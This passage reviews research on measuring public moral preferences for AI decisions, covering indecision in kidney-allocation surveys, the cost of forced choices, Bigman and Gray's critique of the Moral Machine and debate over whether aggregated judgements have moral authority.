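In their model, a person is indifferent when the reasons on both sides add up to less than a threshold. A person is in conflict when the reasons reach that threshold but the two sides differ by less than a set fraction of the total. The table uses 0.25 for both the threshold and the fraction. The first two respondents would give the same mixture of forced answers, although one faces an agonising choice and the other a trivial one. Conflict may also partly explain why people changed their answers when researchers repeated difficult kidney comparisons.

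Earlier, in *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) let people in kidney-allocation experiments say they couldn't decide, and many often did. Their models explain indecision by the options' overall scores. In one model, a person is undecided when the scores are too close. In others, indecision depends on whether the options are desirable at all, or whether both are highly desirable. Flanigan and Si's account of conflict combines closeness with high desirability, but derives both from the competing reasons behind the scores.

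Predicting when people will be undecided is difficult. Dickerson and colleagues found that after further training on human answers, language models expressed indecision more often and agreed more closely with people, but still made errors about when indecision was appropriate.

### What a forced answer costs

To estimate the harm from forcing a choice, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with random weights on five features. The software assumed everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated people followed it even on questions where they were undecided, the software recovered their weights almost exactly. Flanigan and Si then tried three other ways an undecided person might choose an answer.

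Two measures show how much value is lost when the software uses the learned weights to pick one of five candidates. The average loss is the value it gives up by not picking the best candidate, as a percentage of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the most it could lose in any single decision, as a percentage of the largest possible gap.

| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
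|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by their most important feature that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so a system that mostly faces ordinary decisions can tolerate many forced answers. The estimated weights were much less accurate, with errors of 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. For people who went by their most important feature, the estimated weight on it was too high by 0.13 on average, when all the weights add up to 1. These errors would matter if a hospital published the weights as a statement of what the public values. The worst-case losses matter for a system that makes irreversible decisions, although nobody knows how often the worst cases would come up in practice.

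Letting people say "I cannot decide" avoids the distortion, and in the simulations it also sped up learning considerably. Flanigan and Si measured error as the sum of the errors in all five weights, which can be at most 2. In a setting with moderate indecision, software that used these reports brought the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced answers, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the software assumed. When the software discarded the questions people couldn't answer, the error was 0.34. Letting people specify which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference, so a single button would be enough.

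Reports of indecision help to estimate the weights. A forced choice of X suggests only that the reasons for X are stronger. "I cannot decide" suggests that the two sides nearly balance or that neither is strong, and few weight vectors make that true of a given question. A question with three possible answers can also provide up to 1.6 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a question with two.

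Real surveys would probably gain less from recording indecision. The simulated people reported indifference without error, so the test's design accounts for part of the advantage. Flanigan and Si warn that real respondents might report indifference to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit may depend on having software choose the questions. When they made indecision extremely common, forced answers did better. To compare the two methods on the same people, cautious researchers could record the indecision and then ask which option each person would pick if they had to.

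### Refusing to rank people

A respondent can also have a firm view and find neither option acceptable. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age has no way to say so in the Moral Machine, which makes them save either the child or the old person. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment partly because its questions presuppose unequal treatment.

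For their main study, they recruited 1,174 participants from the United States and 1,178 from the United Kingdom to resemble the national populations in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each on a single feature. A randomly chosen 1,129 participants had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

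The answers of people given two options closely matched the Moral Machine's results. Most people who were also given the option of equal treatment chose it on nearly every question. On gender, 87.7 per cent of people with two options saved women, but 97.9 per cent of those with three wanted men and women treated equally. About 80 per cent of the three-option group wanted equal treatment on age. The number of lives was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer.

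Bigman and Gray recognised that people might like the third option just because it didn't mention killing. In a second study of 843 Americans, they reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9 per cent) chose the first car.

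In a reply published alongside the article, Awad and colleagues accept that the method of asking can affect the result, but they object that the first study's third option sounds attractive, when the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The more neutral wording in the second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also argue that Moral Machine users who thought age should not count could have ignored it when they answered. If millions had done so, the data would have shown no preference on age.

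That argument is right about the statistics, since a person who ignores age should get a weight near zero for it. But Moral Machine users chose the young in about 75 of 100 dilemmas between young and old. Users who ignored age would choose the young half the time, so even if everyone else always chose the young, at most half of the users could have been ignoring age. That is well below the 80 per cent who wanted equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's survey.

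Many people who don't want cars to consider a feature probably still use it when they have to choose whom to save. This is more likely than the two samples having held different views. The gender question is good evidence for it, because Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two versions at random. Nearly everyone who was given a third option rejected considering gender. Most of the other group presumably would have too, yet seven in eight of them saved women. Their answers show how they break a tie, but a model fitted to those answers would treat the tie-breaker as a value that the car should act on.

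Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a different kind of question. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could set a slider for each of nine preferences, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Each slider started roughly where the user's earlier answers implied. Over 99 per cent of users who saw the sliders moved at least one, 585,531 people in all. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and whether the car should swerve. Most users still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The only clear contradiction was on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the sliders.

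The sliders' starting positions may have pulled users towards their earlier answers. Awad and colleagues checked this by looking separately at users who moved each slider and found a similar pattern, but a starting position can also influence people who move away from it. Users had also just decided which kinds of people to save in 13 dilemmas. Still, under both methods, people want to save more lives and don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. The results differ on age, and a designer who wanted cars to consider it would need better evidence than forced choices.

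### Whether the answers have moral authority

Even a perfect record of people's judgements would not show that a machine should follow them. Supporters of aggregation argue that individual errors cancel out when many people answer. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, gives conditions under which this works. If 101 people answer independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, and adding more people makes it even less reliable. Nobody can tell whether the people in a moral survey share such a prejudice without some other way of knowing the right answers.

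Bigman and Gray point out that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white characters, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but few people would conclude that cars should act on it. The sliders suggest that something similar happened with social status. Whoever writes the list of features therefore needs a moral principle for deciding which preferences will never count. Freedman and colleagues handled part of this problem by first asking people which facts about kidney patients ought to matter, although prejudice could affect those answers too.

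Another argument for aggregation is that no agreed principles exist to replace it. Awad and colleagues say that simple ethical principles, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, can't resolve the dilemmas that self-driving cars may face. Noothigattu and colleagues turn to voting for a similar reason. This is a practical difficulty, but it doesn't make the most popular answer right. Aggregation also requires principles, because designers have to decide whether strong preferences count for more and how often a minority should get its way, and different answers lead to different decisions.

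The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Aggregation can cancel out people's errors only if there is a correct answer. If disagreement among ethicists means there isn't one, supporters of aggregation could still defend it as a fair procedure, by arguing that people who have to live with a machine's decisions should have a say in them.

This defence depends on who answers. The Moral Machine's users chose to visit the website, and they were mostly young, male and college-educated. This bias may not have distorted the results much in the United States and Britain, where Bigman and Gray's two-option questions gave similar results in samples that resembled the national populations. In those countries, the form of the question seems to matter more than the choice of respondents, but that check doesn't cover the rest of the world. Dickerson and colleagues make a related point about their kidney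 data, which come mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations whose moral priorities may not be shared elsewhere. Reweighting a sample can correct its averages, but it can't add the views of people who weren't surveyed.

Even a representative sample would provide opinions rather than justifications. A patient who is refused a kidney can reasonably ask why, and "most respondents preferred the other patient" gives no reason that the patient could assess or dispute. Democratic laws also bind people who voted against them, but legislatures debate in public, courts can protect individual rights, and voters can remove those responsible. Someone who clicks through 13 dilemmas has heard no opposing arguments and is accountable to nobody. Lee and colleagues came closer to a democratic process by working with a food charity's stakeholders for a year.

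Some of the researchers claim less for their results. Chen and colleagues say that although they used crowd workers, they don't advocate crowdsourcing high-stakes moral judgements. They want planners to understand people's preferences before designing a policy. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues similarly argue that policymakers should anticipate which decisions by self-driving cars would offend the public. Surveys can serve these purposes without having moral authority, because a policymaker who knows what the public thinks can still decide against it.

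Noothigattu and colleagues want a machine to act on the result of the vote only when the law and any agreed principles don't settle the matter. This answers part of the objection, because if a country adopted the German commission's rule against distinguishing people by personal features, the vote could no longer favour the young or the rich. It would decide only the remaining questions, such as how to weigh passengers against pedestrians.

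The case for falling back on a vote is strongest when a machine must act and nobody has time to deliberate. Without a vote, the outcome would depend on an engineer's default setting, and the engineer has no special moral authority either. But designers could also choose at random or keep a self-driving car on course, so they still have to explain why a vote is better. The case is weaker in hospitals, where a committee usually has time to discuss and publish its criteria. Freedman and colleagues' system is an exception because it uses people's preferences only to break ties.
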